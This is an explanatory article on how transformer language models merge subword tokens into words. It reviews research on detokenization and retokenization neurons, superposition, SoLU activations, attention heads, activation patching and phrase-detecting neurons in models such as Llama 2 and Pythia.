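# Detokenization and retokenization neurons in transformer language models

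## What are detokenization and retokenization neurons, and how were they found?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that includes many whole words and word fragments. The word "Trending", for example, may reach a model as two tokens, "Trend" and "ing" (written Trend|ing), neither of which has the meaning of the whole word. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported neurons that seem to deal with this mismatch between tokens and words in models that Anthropic had trained. Detokenization neurons are in the early layers and respond when the last token of a particular word or phrase arrives. Retokenization neurons are near the output, where they respond partway through a word and make its next token more likely.

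Detokenization is also the name for the wider process, whichever parts of the network carry it out: the model combines several tokens into a representation of one word or phrase. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, illustrate it with "table", which can be a single token or the pair ta|ble. Given the pair, the model has to rebuild the concept that the single token would have supplied directly, and it does not always manage this. They fed the open model Llama 2-7B two different splits of "advanced". After ad|vanced, the model's predictions for the next token closely matched its predictions after the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". After advance|d it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet". (Engineers also use "detokenization" for the routine software step that turns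 token numbers back into readable text, which is why Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, describe their program as a tokenizer and detokenizer. That step happens outside the network.)

### Neurons, features and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from the residual stream at one position to the residual stream at another, while the MLP works on each position separately. After the last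 layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at its position and passes it through a nonlinear activation function. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed output vector that the neuron adds back to the residual stream. If r is the residual stream, w_in the neuron's input weights, w_out its output vector and φ the activation function, the neuron adds φ(w_in · r) w_out. A neuron "fires" when its activation is large.

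When a word is split into tokens such as "Trend" and "ing", a neuron at the position of "ing" cannot read from the position of "Trend". If the neuron fires on the "ing" of "Trending" but not on the "ing" of "walking", attention must already have brought some information about the earlier token to the neuron's position.

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this token completes the phrase social security". A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature, which is convenient for researchers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

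The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature also weakly registers as several others, but this does little harm if the features are rarely active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored more, with some interference, when features were mostly absent. Individual words and phrases are also rare (almost every stretch of text lacks the word "Libertarian"), so they seem like natural candidates for superposition, and it is a little surprising that anyone found single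 neurons for them.

### Why Anthropic changed the activation function

In 2021 the Anthropic group worked out in detail how some very small transformers operate, but those transformers had attention layers and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues write that despite significant effort they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model. They suspected that superposition was the obstacle, so they trained new models with an activation function designed to discourage it, and found detokenization and retokenization neurons in those models.

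Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron on its own. The replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, swaps the sigmoid for a softmax over the neurons of the layer:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here x is the vector of values entering the activation function, one per neuron, and the asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication. The softmax entries add to 1, and the exponential gives the largest values nearly all of that total. Each neuron's output is therefore a fraction of its input value. The paper gives three examples with four neurons, worked out below.

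| Input x | softmax(x) | SoLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

With the input (4, 1, 4, 1), large values suppress small ones: the strong neurons start out four times as active as the weak ones and end up about eighty times as active. The other two inputs are relevant to superposition. A feature carried by one neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), loses about 5% of its size, while a feature shared by four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), loses three quarters. The shared feature loses more even when it starts out equally strong. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), but SoLU reduces it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. Training should therefore favor putting a feature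 on one neuron.

SoLU alone made the models noticeably worse at prediction. Adding an extra LayerNorm, a rescaling step, recovered the lost performance, but may also have allowed features spread across neurons to return at small activations. With the extra LayerNorm, SoLU models performed about as well as standard models within 5% of their size, from one layer up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). The neurons described below therefore come from competent language models, though ones with an unusual activation function.

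### What the neurons respond to

Elhage and colleagues then examined neurons in SoLU models of 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Many early-layer neurons responded to compound words or to words that the tokenizer had split. One fired on "ing" when it completed Trend|ing. The early layers also seemed to represent some multi-word phrases, such as "machine learning". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, describe another example from Elhage and colleagues' paper, in which neurons responded to "Libertarian" split into Libert|arian. In GPT-2, the older OpenAI model that Kamoda and colleagues study, the same word can be split into Liber|tarian. The splits differ for no linguistic reason, and a model has to recover the same word from either pair of fragments to use what it has learned about libertarians.

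Other early neurons responded to one token in one kind of text. The group found three that fired on "die", one only in German text, one only in Dutch and one only in Afrikaans. None of them fired on the English "die". The group also found separate neurons for the less-than sign in Python code, in IRC chat logs and in XML or HTML. The sign compares two values in Python, commonly sets off a user's name in a chat log, and opens a tag in XML or HTML.

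Elhage and colleagues discuss all of these under "de-tokenization". In all these cases, the token alone is a poor guide to meaning, which depends on the neighboring text. But "die" and the less-than sign pose a different problem from "Trending", where several tokens have one meaning. A token like "die" has several meanings that the model has to tell apart. Much of the later research uses the term only for the merging of several tokens, which is a narrower idea and easier to test.

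Whether a model had a "die" neuron also seemed to depend on its size. The group saw several cases in which one neuron in a smaller model corresponded to several more specific ones in a larger model. For example, a smaller model might have a neuron for any token that also occurs in English but is German in context, while a larger model had neurons for particular German tokens, such as "die".

The paper proposed a rough layout of the whole network based on these observations. Early layers turn tokens into fairly concrete things, such as a phrase or a word in a given language. Middle layers deal in more abstract properties. One neuron in these layers fired on numbers only when they were counts of people, and another possible feature is "any clause that describes music". Late layers, which contain the retokenization neurons, turn concrete concepts back into tokens. Each retokenization neuron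 fires on one token of a word and raises the logit of the token that should follow. For example, some of these neurons help to write "stragglers" and "nappies".

The 2022 paper described this layout as very preliminary. Its first part, detokenization, has lasted best. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) divides the computation into four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. It keeps the 2022 name for the first stage but does not call any of the others retokenization.

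### How good the 2022 evidence was

The paper includes a careful experiment, but it tested SoLU rather than these neurons. Some of the authors judged randomly chosen neurons without knowing whether each came from a SoLU model or a standard baseline model of the same size. They had one to two minutes per neuron and typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with the tokens where the neuron fired shaded red. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. They judged 600 neurons in all, 60 from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline at each of five model sizes.

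In the models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. Pooled over those four sizes, that is roughly 84 of 240 baseline neurons and 144 of 240 SoLU neurons, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. In the 64-layer models, 33% of baseline neurons and 42% of SoLU neurons passed. That is about 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The authors do not know why the benefit shrank. One of their guesses is that neurons in a larger model represent subtler concepts, which are hard to identify in two minutes of reading.

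The judgments also varied by evaluator. One passed about 20% of the baseline neurons while the other two passed about 40%, though all three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The strict evaluator was apparently less willing to overlook a neuron's small activations. Since all three favored SoLU, I don't expect this to overturn the main comparison, but it does make the absolute percentages less reliable.

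The experiment provides little evidence about detokenization in particular. Evaluators asked whether a neuron had any simple description, so a neuron for music counted the same as a neuron for "Trending", and the percentages cover every layer and every kind of feature. The early-layer examples came from a separate exploration, which Elhage and colleagues said they did not try to make "rigorous or systematic". They gave no count of detokenization neurons and no formal comparison with models that lacked SoLU, although they recalled being unable to find most such neurons before. They also said they were not highly confident in their interpretations of most individual neurons.

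They had a better check for a one-layer model, where a neuron's output goes straight to the logits. Multiplying the neuron's output vector by the final matrix shows which next tokens it favors. One neuron fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words, as expected for a base64 neuron. An early neuron in a 40-layer model also acts through dozens of later layers, and this calculation misses those effects. The text that makes the "Trending" neuron fire is evidence about what it detects, but doesn't show what the rest of the model does with its output.

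The method gave only a partial picture even of what a neuron detects. In a note added after publication, the authors said they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because the strongest activations show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped the strongest activations would be a fair guide to weaker ones, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. The snippets also left out most counterexamples, where the supposed pattern occurs but the neuron does not fire. A neuron that looks like a detector for "Trending" could therefore respond weakly to dozens of unrelated words, or miss many uses of "Trending" itself, and an evaluator would have had little chance of noticing.

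Anthropic's researchers later stopped trying to make language models monosemantic by changing their architecture. Bricken and colleagues explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time, but otherwise must split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, even though this model has no features in superposition. For the same reason, a model with too few neurons can achieve a lower loss with one that fires for "Trending" and something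 unrelated than with one that fires for "Trending" alone.

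## How do early layers turn word pieces into whole words?

The model assembles a word like Trend|ing in two steps. Attention first brings information about the earlier piece to the position of the last one, and an MLP then combines the two to represent the whole word. Most of the experiments behind this account used open models with a few billion parameters, especially Meta's Llama 2-7B. Many of these experiments altered the model's internal activity to see what changed, whereas the 2022 work on the "Trending" neuron only observed when the neuron fired.

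In the simplest case, a single neuron could combine the pieces. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a formula for such a neuron for the name "Michael Jordan" in its *Fact Finding* posts (2023), and the same formula works for "Trending". Let x be 1 if attention has brought the information that the previous token was "Trend", and 0 if not. Let y be 1 if the current token is "ing", and 0 if not. The neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where the activation function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

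| Word | x | y | x + y − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trending | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trends | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| walking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| walked | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron fires only when both pieces are present, which requires the ReLU. A linear unit's outputs for "Trending" and "walks" must add up to the same total as its outputs for "Trends" and "walking", so it cannot give 1 for "Trending" and 0 for the other three.

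The DeepMind team also tested whether a real model works this way, using athletes with two-token names. Attention in the first two layers carried the first name to the surname's position, and five MLP layers then worked out the athlete's sport. The model got worse when the researchers cut the connections between those five layers, which would not happen if independent neurons each recognized a full name in one step. The researchers also measured how much of each important neuron's response depended on the two names occurring together, beyond what each name contributed alone. The neuron's own activation function typically supplied only about 23% of this, so earlier layers had already done much of the combining. Finding an athlete's sport takes more than recognizing the name, but the result suggests that the formula describes the MLPs' task better than their mechanism.

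### How attention finds the earlier pieces

In GPT-2, some of the matching between pieces is visible in the first layer's weights. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which gives every earlier position a score. The current position takes more information from positions with higher scores. Kamoda and colleagues wrote the score between the current position i and an earlier position j as

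s_ij = x_i W x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ

Here x_i and x_j are the rescaled vectors at the two positions, and W and b come from the head's trained weights. In the first layer each x is a token vector plus a position vector, so the score separates into terms for tokens, terms for positions and terms that combine the two. The researchers could therefore calculate how strongly any token directs attention to any other without running the model on text.

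Kamoda and colleagues took "iens" as the current token and scored all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In one of the twelve heads, the top two were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head ranked "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest. Its high scores generally went to the tokens that most often come just before the current one, with an average AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). The position terms favored nearby tokens, so the head tends to find close neighbors that commonly pair with the current token. However, many common pairs, such as "of the", are not words. Kamoda and colleagues also note that single-token words need no merging, and that they have not explained how the model leaves those words alone.

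In Llama 2-7B, later pieces of a word give extra attention to earlier pieces only briefly. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tracked 5,571 two-token words in Wikipedia text and compared the second piece's attention to the first with the attention that single-token words give to the token before them. The second pieces gave more attention in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), then less from layer 3 through layer 17. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) found "subword merging heads" in the lower layers of the same model. These heads bring information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones and matter little otherwise.

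Attention scores alone do not show that a model depends on the information it attends to. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three models questions split into single characters and blocked attention among the characters of each original token. Blocking it in early layers made the original tokens harder to recover from the models' internal vectors and lowered accuracy.

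But token recovery does not fully explain how well a model copes with such input. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on a set of easy science questions, although at most 54% of the original tokens were recoverable at any layer. Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8 points, even though up to 70% were recoverable. The timing of recovery may be part of the reason, since only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in Llama's early layers, but Yang and colleagues could not fully explain the differences between model families.

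### What the last position comes to represent

Kaplan and colleagues first checked whether Llama 2-7B represents words differently from nonsense. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then labeled the vector at each last token as word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbors. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. To test whether the model was only responding to familiar token sequences, they repeated the test at the next-to-last token of longer words, which also follows familiar tokens. Accuracy there reached only 61%, so the difference seems to depend on the word being complete.

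A harder test is to recover the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that has the model express one of its internal vectors in words. They ran a multi-token word through the model, took the vector at its last token, and inserted it as X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from the best layers, 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The researchers suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can represent as units. But the model also has to interpret an unfamiliar kind of input and spell the word, so the test itself may have caused some of the failures.

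Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found evidence that when a vector allows the model to write a word, the vector contains more than a list of the word's pieces. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbors from vectors inside Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. At the last token of multi-token words, and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for identifying the last token itself. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a trace of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole.

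Llama 2-7B can still spell most words from such a vector, so the information about the pieces remains, but no longer in a form that a linear probe can read. The effect is also unreliable for detecting individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list Llama 2-7B's implicit vocabulary, they recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

The whole word also becomes harder to identify in later layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models and found that a word's base form was easiest to identify in early layers, while grammatical features such as past tense remained identifiable throughout.

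### Separating the work of attention and the MLP

To test the MLP's role, Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token, such as "eating", and split them artificially (eat|ing). They then set to zero the MLP outputs that most resembled the vector for the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect. This test is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose the outputs for their resemblance to the word and then checked whether the final vector still resembled it.

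Their second test avoids that problem. They asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It answered 88% correctly with nothing removed, 74% when they removed layer outputs at random, and 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name. The random removals could fall on any layer, so part of the 33-point difference may reflect which layers lost their output. Even so, the model apparently uses the assembled word to answer.

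To separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter artificially split single-token words. They then compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word, near the end of Llama 2-7B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The split po|or scored 0.91 and err|or only 0.48. Both end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring information about that piece to the last position. Other pairs share the first piece, such as fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51). For these, the information available to attention is nearly the same, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

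The researchers then used activation patching. They copied the output of one component from the successful run, such as po|or, into the failed run, such as err|or, and measured how far the failed run moved toward representing "poor". In about 6,400 pairs with the same last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. In about 6,250 pairs with the same first piece, copying that attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%.

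Two controls make the attention result more convincing. Attention in layer 1 also connects ordinary neighboring words, so the researchers repeated the patch with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The patch on split words also made the failed run's top next-token prediction match the prediction after the intact word (here "poor") more often, in 27.6% of cases instead of 3.5%. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word produced a match in only 3.9% of cases.

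Three heads accounted for most of the attention effect, together closing 39% of the gap. The vectors they wrote pointed only very slightly toward the intact word, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. Attention thus seems to supply some information about the first piece, and the MLP does most of the conversion into a word.

This method works only for words that have their own token, because it needs a single-token version for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no such token, and these are the words that most need assembling. For them, the evidence is mainly the attention patterns, the Patchscopes results and the erasure effect.

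### Longer words and other models

Words with more pieces take more layers to combine, but not in proportion. Busigin and Pinter compared splits such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion, and found the first layer at which copying the whole residual stream at the last position closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2-7B, this was layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six.

The middle pieces pass information about the first piece to the last. When the researchers overwrote the vectors at the middle positions with those from the failed run, the last position matched the intact word less well. The middle tokens were the same in both runs, so the overwritten vectors must have been carrying information about the first piece. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. Overwriting all of them at once reduced the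 match by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

Some middle positions also come to represent parts of words. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to every piece of a word while looking for tokens to add to models' vocabularies. In L|ay|la, they recovered "Lay" at the second piece after the first layer, and "Layla" at the last piece by the fifth layer. They found the same progression from longer and longer prefixes to the whole word in several languages. They conclude that the inner lexicon contains parts of words as well as whole words.

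Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers varied with position encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of tokens. They reported a depth of 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding, in which attention scores depend directly on the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 layers for models with learned absolute encoding, which have a separate vector for each position. BLOOM uses a third method, ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens increases. The table shows the first layer, counting from zero, that met the 80% criterion for words of different lengths.

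| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (BLOOM) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Their explanation is that a head in a rotary model can find the previous token directly, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which positions are adjacent. They have not tested this, and no two of the twelve models differ only in position encoding. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share training data, a tokenizer and an activation function. GPT-J, which is rotary, took until layer 1 to combine two-piece words, and GPT-Neo, which is not, took until layer 5. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large.

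The larger GPT-2 models, which use learned absolute positions, took until layer 7 to turn word pieces into whole words. The matching that Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 is therefore probably just the beginning of this process.

### Does the model look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP layers' step as retrieval of a stored representation of the word, once its pieces have come together. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup, in which a layer matches its input to a stored key and returns the stored value. They multiplied the output of Llama 2-7B's layer-1 MLP by a factor α and measured how closely the result matched the intact word. The match rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They concluded that the lack of a threshold or step rules out a lookup.

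It does not, because the scaling happens after the layer has computed its output. Suppose the MLP really were a dictionary that returned a stored vector w for the word. The model adds w to the existing vector r, and the intact word's representation is r + w. If r and w have the same length and are at right angles, the cosine similarity between r + αw and r + w is

(1 + α) / √(2(1 + α²))

This is 0.71 at α = 0, 0.95 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 1, 0.95 at α = 2 and 0.86 at α = 4, so a pure lookup produces the same kind of smooth rise and fall. The example leaves out the later layers. The experiment suggests that these layers do not need a minimum amount of the layer-1 output before the word registers. To learn how the MLP itself works, researchers would have to change its input gradually from one word to another and see whether its output jumps.

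The DeepMind team did vary the input, but they used athletes' names. They compared MLP outputs for real names with outputs for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames. The real names produced larger outputs, so the layers had learned something about particular combinations.

A model probably has to store the connection between a word's pieces and its meaning for at least some words. Feucht and colleagues point out that nothing about "pat" and "rolling" suggests the meaning of "patrolling". Other words are more predictable from their parts. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran two pieces through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then checked whether the sum, after a transformation fitted on other words, matched the vector for the whole word. This worked better for words with meaningful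 parts, such as "prepared", than for words like "limit" (li|mit).

Summing the pieces also worked much better in Aya and Gemma 2 than in Llama 3, where the sums matched poorly after the embedding layer. Peng and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 relies on "non-linear composition or memorization". When the two pieces went through Llama 3 together, so that attention could connect them, the sums matched well in its middle layers. Most of the detailed evidence on the mechanism comes from Llama 2, and other model families may depend less on stored combinations.

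The disagreement is also narrower than the word "retrieval" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft" because several vectors combine to form a word, and a word may be stored in more than one layer. The open question is whether each word has its own dedicated neurons or shares them with many others. The experiments on Llama 2-7B cannot answer it because they patched or removed the outputs of whole heads and layers. The 53% effect could come from a handful of the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer or from most of them.

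## Does each word or phrase have its own neuron?

Most words and phrases probably don't have their own neuron. In the most direct test, researchers found single neurons that told "social security" from other phrases ending in "security", but these neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. It took several neurons together to identify one phrase. Other researchers have found neurons that respond only to one word and its variants, but the clearest examples detect single tokens, which a model does not have to assemble.

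### Testing neurons on compound words

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven sizes of Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models, for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, including "social security" and "prime factors". They chose phrases that mean something quite different from their separate words, so the model's task resembles the one it faces with Trend|ing.

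For each phrase, the researchers collected 2,000 snippets of text that ended with it and 8,000 near misses. Half the near misses had the phrase's first word followed by a different word, and half had its second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that detects only the word "security" would fail this test because it would fire on many near misses. They then trained sparse probes, which can use only a few neurons. A probe with one neuron measures how well that neuron detects the phrase by itself.

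Many single neurons passed almost perfectly. But on much more text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (apparently the start of "International Covenant"). In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples would probably have called it a neuron for German words about beauty. The evaluators of the SoLU models relied on similar examples.

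Combining neurons worked much better. Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from one layer that all fired for "social security" and mostly did not fire for similar phrases. Each neuron also had unrelated triggers, some of which activated it more strongly than "social security" did. But these triggers differed between neurons, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the text. Suppose each neuron reaches 2 for "social security" and up to 4 for its own unrelated triggers. No threshold on a single neuron isolates the phrase, but a threshold of 5 on the sum does, because the phrase scores 6 and everything else scores at most 4.

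Sharing neurons in this way could let a layer cover far more phrases than it has neurons. Each layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia has 8,192 neurons, which is enough to give about 11 million phrases their own set of three, with no two sets sharing more than one neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether phrases correspond to arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, in which case the three neurons would just happen to pick up part of the mixture. They compared the 50 best neurons for each phrase with the 50 best random mixtures, and the individual neurons were better detectors. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also did well, so a phrase may involve many more than three neurons.

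These results show that the information is available to later layers, but not that those layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues ablated some other neurons to see what depended on them, but reported no such test for the "social security" neurons.

### Why phrases can share neurons

There are too many phrases for each to have its own neuron. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion bigrams, while the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 131,072 neurons in total. Most possible bigrams are meaningless, but a model also has to handle longer phrases and many people's names.

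Phrases are also unusually easy to store in superposition, because only one n-gram of a given length can end at a given token. If the last two tokens are "social security", they cannot also be "prime factors", so the model never has to represent both phrases at the same position. It only has to identify which phrase is present. Since a phrase is either present or absent, the model does not need to preserve fine differences in strength.

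Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a construction that stores any number of such features in two dimensions. Place n features at equal distances around a circle of radius α, and let w_i be the vector to feature i. When feature i is present, the model stores w_i. To check for feature j, it computes

ReLU(w_i · w_j + b)

If the two features are d steps apart, their dot product is α² cos(2πd/n). The output should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its nearest neighbors, so α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0. For n = 8, the cosine is 0.707, which gives α² = 1/(1 − 0.707) = 3.41 and b = −2.41.

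| Steps from the feature that is present | Dot product | After adding b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.41 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.41 | −4.83 | 0 |
| 4 | −3.41 | −5.83 | 0 |

The model recovers all eight features exactly from two numbers, but only if one feature is present at a time. If two features that are two steps apart were both present, the output for each would be 1, but the output for the absent feature between them would be 2.41. Adding features also makes the scheme more fragile. With 100 features, α² is about 507 and b about −506, so a small error in the stored vector could produce the wrong answer.

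The construction describes storage in the residual stream after the model has recognized the phrase. It has a separate ReLU for each of the eight features, so it does not explain how a few neurons could recognize many phrases, which is a harder problem. Suppose a neuron adds up evidence from the two words, as in the "Trending" formula, and fires when "social" or "prime" is followed by "security" or "factors". It will detect "social security" and "prime factors", but also fire for "social factors". Other neurons that group the words differently would have to correct the mistake. Gurnee and colleagues say that this kind of interference is not fully understood.

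The researchers did find indirect evidence of superposition in the early layers. The circle requires large weights and a large negative bias, and both grow with the number of features. When the researchers multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector, the product was more negative in the early layers, as predicted. (For the eight-feature circle, this product is −2.41 × 1.85 = −4.46. The paper's formula omits a factor of the radius and gives −2.41, but the trend is the same.) The researchers call the evidence suggestive because something else could produce the same weights.

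In the middle layers, by contrast, the same probing method found neurons that seemed to respond to one broad property, such as French text. Removing one French neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. A property like "this text is French" applies to many tokens, and the model infers it from many small clues, so interference would probably do more harm.

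### Neurons that detect one token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many neurons in early layers that seem dedicated to a few specific tokens. They studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, so a neuron that isn't firing has an activation of exactly zero. They called a neuron a token detector if no more than five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings and it fired at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of them. Most responded to several forms of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and the same forms with a space in front.

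More than 80% of the detectors wrote an output vector that pointed away from the tokens they detected. The "weather" neuron, for instance, promoted "patterns" and "conditions" and suppressed "weather". This may help the model move from representing the current token to predicting the next one.

A token detector, unlike the "Trending" neuron, fires on its token regardless of what came before, so a detector for "ing" would fire on both "Trending" and "walking". It needs no information from attention and does not merge tokens.

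In the paper's appendix, Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a trigram detector if no more than 50 three-token sequences met the same 95% criteria. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. But this test does not require the earlier tokens to affect the neuron, so a neuron that responds to one uncommon token could also qualify if that token followed fewer than 50 different pairs of tokens in the researchers' sample. For bigrams, the appendix only groups neurons by how many bigrams trigger them, which also doesn't show whether the first token matters.

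The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they look.

| | Gurnee and colleagues | Voita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | OPT, 125 million to 66 billion parameters |
| Activation function | GeLU | ReLU |
| Test | Does the neuron separate a phrase from near misses? | Do a few tokens or trigrams explain nearly all of its firings? |
| Text used to look for other triggers | 300 million tokens | Over 5 million tokens |

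A large model has enough neurons to give many single tokens their own, because there are only about 50,000 tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers can have dedicated neurons because they deal with a limited number of simple patterns. This explanation is plausible for tokens but much less so for phrases. Some of their detectors may also respond to rare triggers that did not appear in the 5 million tokens of text they used.

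The largest OPT model has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model, so it might have room for dedicated phrase neurons. Within the Pythia family, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that the number of neurons their probes needed for compound words changed little with model size. Testing the largest OPT model on their near misses would be a good way to check whether size matters.

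### What SoLU may have hidden

The "Trending" neuron came from a SoLU model, but even those models may have spread many features across neurons. Elhage and colleagues added an extra LayerNorm, which can restore the features that SoLU suppresses. Without it, a SoLU model performed like a standard model 30–50% smaller.

LayerNorm subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking every activation by the same factor does not change its output. In a layer of 100 neurons, for example, a feature might set 20 neurons to 1 and the rest to 0. SoLU reduces each 1 to about 0.02. LayerNorm then turns the 0.02s into 2 and the zeros into −0.5, the same values it would have produced without SoLU. The feature looks negligible to a researcher who examines activations before LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, but later layers receive it at full strength.

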